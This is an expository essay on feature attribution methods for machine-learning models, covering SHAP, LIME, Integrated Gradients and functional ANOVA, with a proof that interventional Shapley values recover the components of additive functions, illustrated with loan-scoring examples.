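# When feature attributions recover a non-linear function, and what local explanations cannot show

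## Attributions, additive models and the question of faithfulness

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of a trained machine-learning model. They assign a number to each input feature, which readers commonly take as the feature's share in the prediction. A bank that scores loan applicants, for example, can attach to each score a list showing how much age, income and the number of open accounts counted for that applicant. Researchers developed these methods because many accurate models, such as large ensembles of decision trees or neural networks, are too complicated to read directly. Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but explaining a complex model requires a simpler model that approximates it.

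Here the model is a function $f$ that takes $d$ features, $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$, and returns one number, such as a price, a score or the probability of a class. A local post-hoc explanation concerns the prediction at one point $x$ ("local") and is computed after training ("post-hoc"). A feature attribution is a local post-hoc explanation that assigns a number to each feature or group of features.

Such explanations can reveal faults in a classifier that has high accuracy. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of the held-out messages right. The explanation of one prediction gave high weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the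 atheism class.

### Additive functions and interactions

Suppose the bank's score is the sum of an age effect and an income effect:

$$f(\text{age},\text{income}) = f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{income}).$$

The age effect rises until fifty and then falls. The income effect adds ten points for every doubling of income. Neither curve is a straight line, so $f$ is non-linear, but doubling income adds the same ten points at any age. A sum of one-feature functions like this is called an additive function or, in statistics, a generalized additive model (GAM). Such models are attractive because a person can draw each term as a curve and understand the whole model from the drawings.

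Suppose the bank also adds five points for applicants under thirty who earn more than 60,000. A rise in income from 40,000 to 80,000 then adds ten points to a forty-year-old's score and fifteen to a twenty-five-year-old's. No sum of an age curve and an income curve can produce that difference, because in such a sum the gain from income does not depend on age. The extra term is an interaction, which is a term in two or more features that cannot be written as a sum of terms in fewer features.

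Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, give the general definition. A function is a GAM of order $n$ if

$$f(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\},\;|S|\le n} f_S(x_S),$$

where $S$ runs over groups of at most $n$ features and each component function $f_S$ depends only on the features in its group. The additive loan score has order 1, and the score with the bonus for young high earners has order 2. Every function of $d$ features has order at most $d$, since a single term may contain all of them, so the definition restricts a function only when $n$ is smaller than $d$.

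The components are not unique. Adding three points to the age curve and subtracting three from the income curve leaves every score unchanged. Interactions allow even more ways to write the same model, because part of a two-feature term can be moved into the one-feature curves. Any claim that an attribution recovers "the" components therefore needs a convention for choosing one way to write the sum.

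### Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Shapley values

The gradient gives feature $i$ the partial derivative $\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ moves slightly and the others stay fixed. It depends only on how $f$ behaves near $x$, so it can miss changes in the output farther away. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of the one-feature function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at $x=0$.

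Their own method, Integrated Gradients, compares $x$ with a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as an all-black image, and collects the slopes on the straight line between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In words, it multiplies the distance that feature $i$ covers from baseline to $x$ by the average slope along the way. In the example, the distance is 2 and the average slope is one half, so the feature receives 1, the whole change in output. This illustrates completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the output at the baseline, or minus the average output if the baseline is a distribution. Sundararajan and colleagues stated completeness for every function that is differentiable almost everywhere, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues,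 2022) points out that this is too broad. Completeness holds if $f$ is continuously differentiable. It also holds if there is a bound on how steeply $f$ can change and $f$ is differentiable at almost every point of every line from baseline to input. A line that runs along a kink violates this differentiability condition.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model $g$ to the outputs of $f$ at randomly altered copies of $x$, with more weight on copies close to $x$, and returns the coefficients of $g$:

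$$\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $G$ is usually the class of linear models, $z$ is an altered copy of $x$, $z'$ is a simplified version of $z$ in zeros and ones, $D$ is a distance and $\Omega$ penalises complicated choices of $g$. For tables of numbers, the simplification affects what the coefficients mean. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how LIME cuts each feature into bins, four by default, draws new points from the bins, and records a one for every feature that lands in the same bin as $x$. The coefficient for income therefore compares incomes in the applicant's own bracket with incomes outside it, and is not a slope in income.

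Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. When the players are features, the payoff of a group $S$ is $v(S)$, the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ have their values fixed at those of $x$. The rule that gives $v(S)$ is the value function, and the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

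The same number can be computed by fixing the features one at a time in some order, recording how much the expected output changes when feature $i$ is fixed, and averaging that change over all orders. The values for all features sum to $f(x)$ minus the average prediction, a property called completeness.

Lundberg and Lee called this use of Shapley values SHAP. They proved that it is the only attribution that satisfies completeness and two further properties: an absent feature gets zero attribution, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. This result holds for a given value function but does not determine which one to use. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists several from the literature that produce very different attributions.

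### Two value functions

Two of them matter most. They differ in how they fill in the features outside $S$, written $\bar S$:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

Interventional SHAP draws the missing features from their overall distribution in the data, regardless of the fixed ones. Observational SHAP draws them from the cases that share the fixed values. If $S$ contains only age, fixed at 22, the interventional version averages over everyone's incomes and the observational version over the incomes of 22-year-olds. *shapr* (2025), a paper on the software package of that name, notes that recent work often calls these versions "marginal" and "conditional" respectively. Much of the later confusion arose because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational function but approximated it with the interventional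 one, which is easier to compute.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a small example where the observational and interventional functions produce different attributions. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, so that the model ignores $x_2$, and let both features be 0 or 1 with equal probability and always equal to each other. At the point $(1,1)$ the prediction exceeds the average by one half. Under the observational function, fixing $x_2=1$ first raises the expected output from one half to 1, because $x_1$ must then be 1 too. Fixing it after $x_1$ changes nothing. The attribution to $x_2$ is the average of these two changes, one quarter, so the unused feature gets half the credit. Under the interventional function it gets zero. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is the right one, because the inputs of an algorithm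 are causes of its output, and setting one input by hand leaves the distribution of the others unchanged.

However, the interventional version evaluates the model on combinations that never occur, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history, where the model's output may mean little. Observational SHAP avoids such combinations but needs a conditional distribution that is typically unknown and has to be estimated, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges. The attributions can depend more on this estimate than on the model. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an input that shares no feature value with any other input in the training data. If the conditional distribution is taken directly from the raw data, fixing any single feature leaves only that input, so all features receive the same attribution whatever the model does.

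In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose, and they compare the two on two tasks. For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with the population mean in that order. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted log odds of default much faster. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change that such a replacement causes. For the second, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model. The observational ranking found more of the 40, because a sparse model tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and observational values spread credit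 over the rest. Observational values therefore help more in learning about the biology, but they also credit genes that the fitted model does not use.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use observational or interventional values. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses only observational values, on the grounds that interventional values overemphasise the algebra of the model at the expense of the statistics of the data. Interventional values are the natural candidate when the question is whether an attribution describes $f$ itself.

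### The linear case

Let $f(x)=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d$. Whatever features are already fixed, fixing feature $i$ as well replaces the average $w_i\,\mathbb{E}[X_i]$ by $w_ix_i$. The change is the same in every order, so averaging over orders does nothing, and

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i]).$$

Lundberg and Lee give this formula for independent features. It also holds for interventional SHAP when the features are dependent. The gradient is $w_i$. Integrated Gradients gives $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$, which equals the SHAP value if the baseline is the average input.

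A linear loan score might add 0.5 points for each year of age and 0.2 points for each thousand of income. One applicant is 40, the average age of applicants, and earns 80,000, compared with an average of 50,000.

| Method | Age | Income | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.2 | points per year, points per thousand |
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | 6 | points above the average score |
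| Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero | 20 | 16 | points above the score at zero |

Every entry is correct, but the rows measure different properties of the same function. Depending on the row, age has the larger number, appears irrelevant, or comes out slightly ahead of income.

Garreau and von Luxburg derived LIME's average coefficients for a linear $f$, with normally distributed data and no penalty term. Each coefficient is the partial derivative $w_i$ times a factor that depends on the edges of the bin, the width of the weighting kernel and the position of $x_i$. For some kernel widths this factor is zero, and the feature then drops out of the average explanation however large $w_i$ is.

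Correlation between features changes the observational Shapley values even when the model is additive. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the model is $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, all features have mean 0 and variance 1, and the point explained is $(1,1,1)$. With independent features, the Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, knowing that $x_2=1$ raises the expected value of $x_3$ from 0 to $\rho$, and the Shapley values of $x_2$ and $x_3$ become $2+\rho/2$ and $3-\rho/2$. At $\rho=0.8$ they are 2.4 and 2.6, although the model's weights are still 2 and 3.

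### Two questions about faithfulness

Researchers ask that explanations be "faithful" to the model, but they mean different things by it. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it matches the model's behaviour near $x$. Lundberg and Lee require that the attributions add up to the prediction. This requirement is weak on its own, because a method that always credited the first feature with the entire difference between the prediction and the baseline would meet it. Bordt and von Luxburg more strictly require the attributions to equal the component functions of $f$ at $x$, and they prove that interventional SHAP satisfies this for additive functions, even when the features depend on one another.

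That theorem bears on a first question: for which non-linear functions does an attribution give something true about the function? The linear case cannot settle this, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere and no interactions between features.

The other question is what a reader may infer from an attribution. People consult attributions to learn things that cannot be read directly from the numbers. Bilodeau and colleagues give the examples of whether a higher credit score would change an applicant's predicted risk of default, and whether a model relies on a watermark in an X-ray image. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) treat the question more generally, calling an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could still be. A correct attribution can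 still leave many functions possible. The SHAP value of zero for the forty-year-old's age is correct for a score that adds half a point per year, but it would also be correct for a score that ignored age.

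## What it means to recover a function's components

Suppose a model has the form $f(x)=\sum_S f_S(x_S)$, and an attribution method gives each group of features $S$ a number $\Phi_S(x)$ at the explained point. The method recovers the components of $f$ if, for every non-empty group $S$ and every point $x$,

$$\Phi_S(x)=f_S(x_S)+c_S,$$

where $c_S$ is a known constant that does not depend on $x$. For an additive function only single features matter, and the condition becomes $\phi_i(x)=f_i(x_i)+c_i$. The interventional SHAP values of a linear model satisfy it, with component $w_ix_i$ and constant $-w_i\,\mathbb{E}[X_i]$.

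If the attribution to age equals the age component plus a constant, two applicants of the same age get the same attribution for age, whatever their incomes. Anyone can check this by plotting many applicants' age attributions against their ages, since the points should all lie on a single curve. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) calls explanations with this property global, because each component describes the function for everyone who shares the relevant feature values.

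### Completeness, local approximation and human expectation

An attribution can satisfy completeness without recovering the components. Bordt and von Luxburg give an example with $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2$, where the features are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The observational SHAP value of $x_1$ is $(1+\rho/2)\,x_1-(\rho/2)\,x_2$, and the SHAP values of the two features sum to the prediction. But when $\rho=0.8$ and $x_1=1$, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is 1 if $x_2=1$ and 1.8 if $x_2=-1$, although the component of $x_1$ is 1 in both cases.

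Recovery concerns the height of a component's curve, while local approximation concerns its slope, and neither determines the other. In the loan score, the age effect rises until fifty and then falls. Its slope at fifty is zero, so a linear approximation around a fifty-year-old applicant correctly gives age no weight. A method with the recovery property gives the same applicant the highest age attribution, because the curve peaks there.

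People also tend to judge an explanation by whether it looks sensible, but a faithful explanation of an inaccurate model can look wrong. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) trained two neural networks on 50,000 data points generated from a known additive formula. The larger network had a typical prediction error of 0.14 and the smaller one 0.46. An additive model fitted directly to the data had an error of only 0.02, so additive curves were flexible enough to represent the formula. The researchers then explained each network with additive curves. The curves for the small network differed notably from the formula and predicted the data with an error of 0.46, the same as the network's. Anyone expecting the formula would have rejected these curves, although the discrepancy came from the network.

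*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) cites an additive model of medical records that associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. An attribution that recovers this model's components has to reproduce that association, however implausible it looks to a doctor.

Günther and colleagues point out that faithfulness to the model may require very little of an explanation. For example, an "explanation" that simply repeats the prediction $f(x)$ depends on the model, is specific to the point, contains nothing invented, and meets many of the published criteria for good explanations, but it is useless because the user already had the prediction. Their own criterion, informativeness, is stronger than faithfulness. For an additive function of several features, recovery rules out repeating $f(x)$ because it requires a separate number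 for each component. However, any function can also be written as a single component, $f$ itself, and repeating $f(x)$ recovers that component perfectly. The value of recovery therefore depends on the decomposition.

### One function with many decompositions

For any numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$x_1x_2=(x_1-a)(x_2-b)+b\,x_1+a\,x_2-ab,$$

as multiplying out the right-hand side confirms. Each choice of $a$ and $b$ splits the same product into a constant, two one-feature terms and a two-feature term. At the point $(0.8,\,0.4)$ the output is 0.32, and the terms are:

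| Choice | Constant | Term in $x_1$ | Term in $x_2$ | Two-feature term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=b=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| $a=b=0.5$ | −0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.03 |
| $a=b=1$ | −1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| $a=b=-1$ | −1 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 2.52 |

The term for $x_1$ is zero, positive or negative depending on the row. All four formulas return the same output for every input, so no test of the model could show which row is right. Rewriting a function in this way can also remove one-feature terms that seem to be present. Lengerich and colleagues give a case that amounts to $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2=(x_1+1)(x_2+1)-1$, where the right-hand side has no one-feature terms.

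They also show that yes-or-no features allow contradictory descriptions of one function. Suppose a bank gives one point to applicants who have both a job and savings. It could instead give one point for a job and one for savings, then subtract one from anyone who has at least one of the two. Every applicant would get the same score under both rules, but only the second counts a job and savings separately.

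The textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* gives an absurd decomposition of a function of three features. The component of $x_1$ is $2x_1$ plus the number of shoes you own, all other one- and two-feature terms are zero, and the three-feature term is the prediction minus the other terms. The terms add up to the prediction, as they would for any choice of the first component.

If we allow only one-feature terms, the components of an additive function are unique up to constants. Suppose $f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)=g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)$ for all inputs. Then $f_1(x_1)-g_1(x_1)=g_2(x_2)-f_2(x_2)$. The left side does not change with $x_2$ and the right side does not change with $x_1$, so both must equal a constant. This argument requires the equality to hold for all combinations of feature values, including those that never occur in the data. If $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data and we compare functions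 only at observed points, then $x_1+x_2$ and $2x_1$ are the same function. Tan and colleagues therefore warn that an additive model with correlated components has no unique additive explanation.

### Functional ANOVA and purification

Functional ANOVA, which takes its name from the statistical analysis of variance, is the best-known convention for choosing among decompositions. Its idea is that a term should contain nothing that a smaller term could carry. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, give the rule for independent features:

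$$f_S(x_S)=\mathbb{E}\Big[f(X)-\sum_{L\subsetneq S}f_L(X_L)\;\Big|\;X_S=x_S\Big].$$

The constant is the average output. The component of age is the average output at a given age minus the constant, and the component of age and income is the average output at a given age and income minus the constant and both one-feature components. Each component then averages to zero over any one of its features, no two components are correlated, and their variances add up to the variance of $f$.

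Dependent features need a modified rule. Hooker developed a weighted version in 2007 because the usual diagnostics can overemphasize the function's behavior in regions of very low probability. It requires each component to be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features. For example, the interaction of age and income must not correlate with any function of age alone, but it may correlate with the interaction of income and debt. The simple formula above no longer applies, and all components have to be found together. *Understanding black-box models with dependent inputs through a generalization of Hoeffding's decomposition* (2023) proves that dependent features still permit a unique decomposition under two conditions, which rule out perfect functional dependence between features and degenerate statistical dependence. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues note that estimating this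 decomposition from data remains difficult.

For models whose output is constant within bins, such as tree ensembles, Lengerich and colleagues compute the functional ANOVA decomposition exactly with an algorithm they call purification. The algorithm moves effects between terms without changing any prediction. It starts from a table of two-feature values, subtracts each row's mean from that row and adds the mean to the corresponding one-feature term. It does the same for the columns, and repeats both steps until every row and column averages zero. Finally, it moves the means of the one-feature terms into the constant.

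The bonus for having both a job and savings is a table with a 1 for applicants who have both and a 0 for everyone else. If all four combinations are equally common, purification gives a constant of 0.25, a job effect of +0.25 for those with a job and −0.25 for those without, and the same for savings. The interaction is +0.25 for applicants who have both or neither and −0.25 for the rest. Purifying the other rule, with two rewards and a penalty, gives the same terms, so the two descriptions no longer contradict each other.

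Purification can greatly change how real models are interpreted. In a tree-based model of Californian house prices, the raw interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, but the purified interaction did not. Purification also changed the interpretation of an earlier simulation study, which had concluded that random forests are poor at learning interactions between genetic variants. Four of the study's five data-generating formulas had pure interactions of the same strength but different one-feature effects, which were three times as large in one formula as in another. Lengerich and colleagues interpreted the results more optimistically, concluding that the forests preferentially found interactions between variants whose own effects were strong.

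The result still depends on how common each combination of values is. Lengerich and colleagues tried several weightings of these combinations on a model trained to imitate COMPAS, a score of reoffending risk that guides bail decisions in the United States. The strength of the one-feature effects varied significantly between weightings. They consider the true data distribution the correct weighting but acknowledge that it is seldom known.

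### The decomposition behind a value function

Choosing a value function also means choosing a decomposition. To see this, treat $v(x_S,S)$ as the total of all components whose features are fixed:

$$v(x_S,S)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}f_L(x_L).$$

We can solve these equations for the components, starting with the smallest group. The empty group gives $f_\emptyset=v(\emptyset)$. A single feature gives $f_1=v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)$. For two features we subtract the constant and both one-feature components from $v(\{1,2\})$, which leaves $f_{12}=v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\emptyset)$. The general solution is

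$$f_S(x_S)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(x_L,L).$$

Substituting the first formula into this one shows why it works. A component $f_K$ appears once for every group $L$ that contains $K$ and lies within $S$, with alternating signs, and these appearances cancel unless $K=S$. Combinatorialists call this operation the Möbius transform, and game theorists call the resulting terms Harsanyi dividends.

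The formula yields proper components only if $v(x_S,S)$ depends only on the coordinates of $x$ in $S$ and equals $f(x)$ when all features are fixed. Both SHAP value functions meet these conditions. A value function would violate the first condition if it filled in the missing features from data points close to $x$ in every coordinate, because the "age component" would then change with the applicant's income.

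Bordt and von Luxburg also prove the converse. Take any decomposition of $f$ and define $v(x_S,S)$ as the sum of its components on subsets of $S$. This value function satisfies both conditions, and its Möbius transform gives back the original decomposition. Decompositions of $f$ therefore correspond one to one with value functions that use only the fixed coordinates, so choosing between interventional and observational SHAP also means choosing what the components of $f$ are.

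For $f=x_1x_2$, with independent features uniform on $[0,1]$, the calculation is short. The average of each feature is 0.5, so $v(\emptyset)=0.25$, $v(\{1\})=0.5\,x_1$, $v(\{2\})=0.5\,x_2$ and $v(\{1,2\})=x_1x_2$. The components are

$$f_\emptyset=0.25,\qquad f_i(x_i)=0.5\,x_i-0.25,\qquad f_{12}(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5).$$

This is the row $a=b=0.5$ of the earlier table, except that part of the constant has moved into the one-feature terms. A formula that looks like a pure interaction now has two linear effects that account for six sevenths of the output's variance. *Functional Decomposition* explains this intuitively: when both features are positive, raising $x_1$ always raises the product, so it would be strange to say that $x_1$ has no effect of its own. If the features were independent with mean zero, raising $x_1$ would lower the product as often as it raised it, and the one-feature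 effects would vanish.

With independent features, the two SHAP value functions and functional ANOVA all lead to the same components. Herren and colleagues derive this agreement for the observational function, which coincides with the interventional one under independence. Once the features are correlated, the conventions diverge. Let $f=x_1x_2$ again, with jointly normal features of mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The constant is 0.5 under every convention, but the component of $x_1$ differs:

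| Convention | Component of $x_1$ |
|---|---|
| Interventional value function | $-0.5$ for every $x_1$ |
| Observational value function | $0.5\,(x_1^2-1)$ |
| Weighted functional ANOVA | $0.4\,(x_1^2-1)$ |

The two parabolas reflect the data, in which a very high $x_1$ tends to come with a high $x_2$ and a very low $x_1$ with a low $x_2$, so the product is typically large at both ends. The interventional function does not account for this correlation and gives $x_1$ a flat component. Hiabu and colleagues characterise the interventional decomposition without reference to games, as the only one in which, for every group of features, the components involving any of those features sum to zero when averaged over the group's joint distribution.

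### What does not depend on the convention

If every decomposition has its own value function, then a suitable attribution recovers each way of writing $f$. Computing Shapley values from a decomposition doesn't rule out bad choices either, since, as *PDD-SHAP* (2022) notes, this step works for any decomposition. A claim of recovery would then mean little until someone states the convention for choosing the decomposition.

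For interactions this objection is largely right. Tan and colleagues compared several methods on a function with interactions and concluded that all the ways of allocating the interactions were valid and that no measurement could show which was better. Researchers also recommend different conventions. Lengerich and colleagues favour functional ANOVA, Hiabu and colleagues favour the interventional decomposition, and *Functional Decomposition* recommends accumulated local effects, partly because they do not require an estimate of the joint distribution. Even a single convention may give several answers. Borgonovo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Mixtures*, point out that results are no longer unique when an analyst considers several plausible input distributions separately. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) advocates estimating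 the whole decomposition instead of only SHAP values. The components still depend on the convention, but a reader can then see how much of a prediction the convention assigns to interactions.

The objection mostly does not apply to additive functions, because their one-feature components are unique up to constants. A convention can still fail by adding two-feature terms that the function does not need. The observational value function does this for $x_1+x_2$ when the features are correlated. Bordt and von Luxburg calculate its components as $(1+\rho)x_1$, $(1+\rho)x_2$ and $-\rho(x_1+x_2)$. The interventional value function and weighted functional ANOVA leave the sum as it is, so recovering an additive function is a substantive property that a method can lack.

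Some facts about interactions are independent of the convention too. Change $x_1$ to $x_1'$ and $x_2$ to $x_2'$, first separately and then together, and compute

$$f(x_1',x_2')-f(x_1',x_2)-f(x_1,x_2')+f(x_1,x_2).$$

All constants and one-feature terms cancel. For the product, the result is $(x_1'-x_1)(x_2'-x_2)$ for any $a$ and $b$. A function of two features is additive if the result is zero for every pair of changes; otherwise, no convention can make the function additive. More generally, the smallest order needed to write $f$ depends only on $f$.

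That order depends on the scale of the output. Lengerich and colleagues discuss the puzzle that, for positive features, the product $x_1x_2$ has an interaction but its logarithm, $\log(x_1x_2)=\log x_1+\log x_2$, has none. Similarly, a logistic regression is additive in the log odds of default but generally has interactions in the probability of default. Whether a recovery guarantee for additive functions covers it therefore depends on which of the two outputs the attribution explains.

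## Shapley values on functions without interactions

Interventional SHAP recovers every additive function. The attribution to each feature equals that feature's component at the explained point minus the component's average. Bordt and von Luxburg proved this as the simplest case of a theorem that also covers functions with interactions, if the explanation includes terms for groups of features. The simplest case has a short separate proof that makes the assumptions about the model and the data easy to see.

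### The theorem and its proof

Let $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$, where each component has a finite average over the data. Then the interventional SHAP value of every feature $j$ at every point $x$ is

$$\phi_j(x)=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

This is recovery with the constant $c_j=-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$.

To prove it, fix the features in a group $S$ at their values in $x$ and draw the others from the data. The components of the fixed features take their values at $x$, and the remaining components contribute their averages:

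$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\sum_{i\in S}f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i\notin S}\mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)].$$

Now fix feature $j$ as well. Only one term changes, from the average of $f_j$ to its value at $x_j$, so

$$v_{\text{int}}(S\cup\{j\})-v_{\text{int}}(S)=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

The right-hand side does not contain $S$, so fixing feature $j$ has the same effect whatever is already fixed. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of these differences, and it remains to show that the weights sum to one. There are $\binom{d-1}{s}$ groups of size $s$ that leave out $j$, and each has weight $s!\,(d-s-1)!/d!$. Together they have weight

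$$\binom{d-1}{s}\,\frac{s!\,(d-s-1)!}{d!}=\frac{1}{d}.$$

The size $s$ runs from 0 to $d-1$, so there are $d$ sizes, each with weight $1/d$. These weights sum to 1, so the weighted sum equals the common difference, which completes the proof.

The features may depend on one another in any way, because the proof only splits the average of a sum into a sum of averages, which is valid even for dependent features. Interventional SHAP preserves the correlations among the features it draws from the data, but the average of an additive function depends only on the distribution of each feature separately.

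The components may also have jumps, kinks or flat stretches, because the proof uses only their values and averages, not their derivatives. But the function must be additive. If age interacted with income, the effect of fixing age would depend on whether income was already fixed, and the second formula would fail.

Bordt and von Luxburg use a longer argument because they want to cover interactions. They start from the decomposition corresponding to the interventional value function and show that, for an additive $f$, every component involving two or more features is zero. The Shapley values therefore equal the one-feature components.

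### A step and a square

Let

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathbf{1}[x_1>0.5]+x_2^2,$$

where the first term is 1 if $x_1$ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Both features are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. The step has average 0.5 and the square has average $1/3$, so the mean output is 0.833. At the point $(0.6,\,0.5)$ the output is $1+0.25=1.25$. With only $x_1$ fixed, the expected output is 1.333, and with only $x_2$ fixed, it is 0.75. The two possible orders give these changes:

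| Order | Change from fixing $x_1$ | Change from fixing $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first | $1.333-0.833=0.5$ | $1.25-1.333=-0.083$ |
| $x_2$ first | $1.25-0.75=0.5$ | $0.75-0.833=-0.083$ |

The attributions are 0.5 and −0.083. They sum to 0.417, the difference between the prediction and the mean. The attribution to $x_1$ is 0.5 everywhere above the threshold and −0.5 elsewhere, so it reproduces the jump exactly. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is zero at this point.

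The attribution to $x_2$ is negative, even though a square never is, because 0.25 is below the average of the squares. It turns positive once $x_2$ exceeds about 0.577. The shape of each attribution curve comes from the model, and changing the population only moves the curve up or down. For example, if the data contained only cases with $x_1$ above 0.5, the attribution to $x_1$ would be zero for all of them.

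Researchers have disagreed about this dependence on the population. Sundararajan and Najmi considered $f=x_1+x_2$ with independent features that each take the value 1 or 2. The first feature is 2 with probability $p$, and the second is 2 with probability $q$. At $(2,2)$ the attributions are $1-p$ and $1-q$. If $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$, the first feature gets 0.1 and the second 0.9, although the function treats them identically and they have the same value. Sundararajan and Najmi regarded this as a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues replied that it makes sense, because the value farther from its mean contributes more to the output's deviation from its mean. In terms of the theorem, both features have the same component and differ only in the constant. The constant cancels when we compare the same feature across two cases, but it can change how features rank within one case.

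### From the attributions back to the function

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out the converse of the theorem in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. If each SHAP value depends only on its own feature, then $f$ is additive, because completeness makes $f(x)$ a constant plus the sum of $\phi_1(x_1),\dots,\phi_d(x_d)$. A function is therefore additive exactly when, for every feature, plotting the SHAP values against the feature's values gives a single curve.

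Günther and colleagues consider exact additivity unrealistic in practice and also prove an approximate version of the result. In a region around the explained point, a feature's SHAP values may vary even among points that share the same value of that feature. If this variance is on average at most $\varepsilon$ for each of the $d$ features, some additive function matches $f$ in the region with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$.

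Each component of the additive function gives the average SHAP value at each value of its feature. The function's error at a point is the sum of the $d$ SHAP values' deviations from these averages. The square of a sum of $d$ numbers is at most $d$ times the sum of their squares, so with ten features whose SHAP values typically deviate by 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.1. This bound allows for the worst case, in which all the deviations have the same sign.

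Plotting a feature's SHAP values against the feature for real cases tests additivity only where there are data. Suppose $f=x_1x_2$, and $x_2$ is always equal to $x_1$ in the data, with mean 0 and variance 1. The interventional SHAP value of $x_1$ is $(x_1x_2-1)/2$. For real cases this equals $(x_1^2-1)/2$, so the plotted points fall exactly on a curve even though the function is a pure interaction. The curve is accurate for those cases because $f$ equals $x_1^2$ there. But if someone changed $x_1$ alone, the output would change linearly.

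### Kernel SHAP on a trained model

The theorem concerns exact Shapley values, whereas most software computes approximations. Kernel SHAP, the approximation that Lundberg and Lee introduced, exploits the fact that Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem. As Janzing and colleagues describe it, the method looks for numbers $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d$ that minimise

$$\sum_{T}k(T)\Big[v(T)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{j\in T}\phi_j\Big]^2,\qquad k(T)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|T|}\,|T|\,(d-|T|)},$$

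where $T$ runs over groups of features and the $\phi_j$ must sum to $f(x)-v(\emptyset)$. The software samples some of the groups and estimates each $v(T)$ by averaging the model's output over a sample of background cases.

For an additive function this approximation should work very well. If the software uses the same background sample throughout, $v(T)-v(\emptyset)$ is the sum, over the features in $T$, of $f_j(x_j)$ minus the sample average of $f_j$. These differences fit every group exactly, so the software can sample any set of groups that is enough to determine the solution. The only remaining error is the gap between each component's sample average and its true average, which shifts all of a feature's attributions by the same amount and leaves the shape of the curve unchanged.

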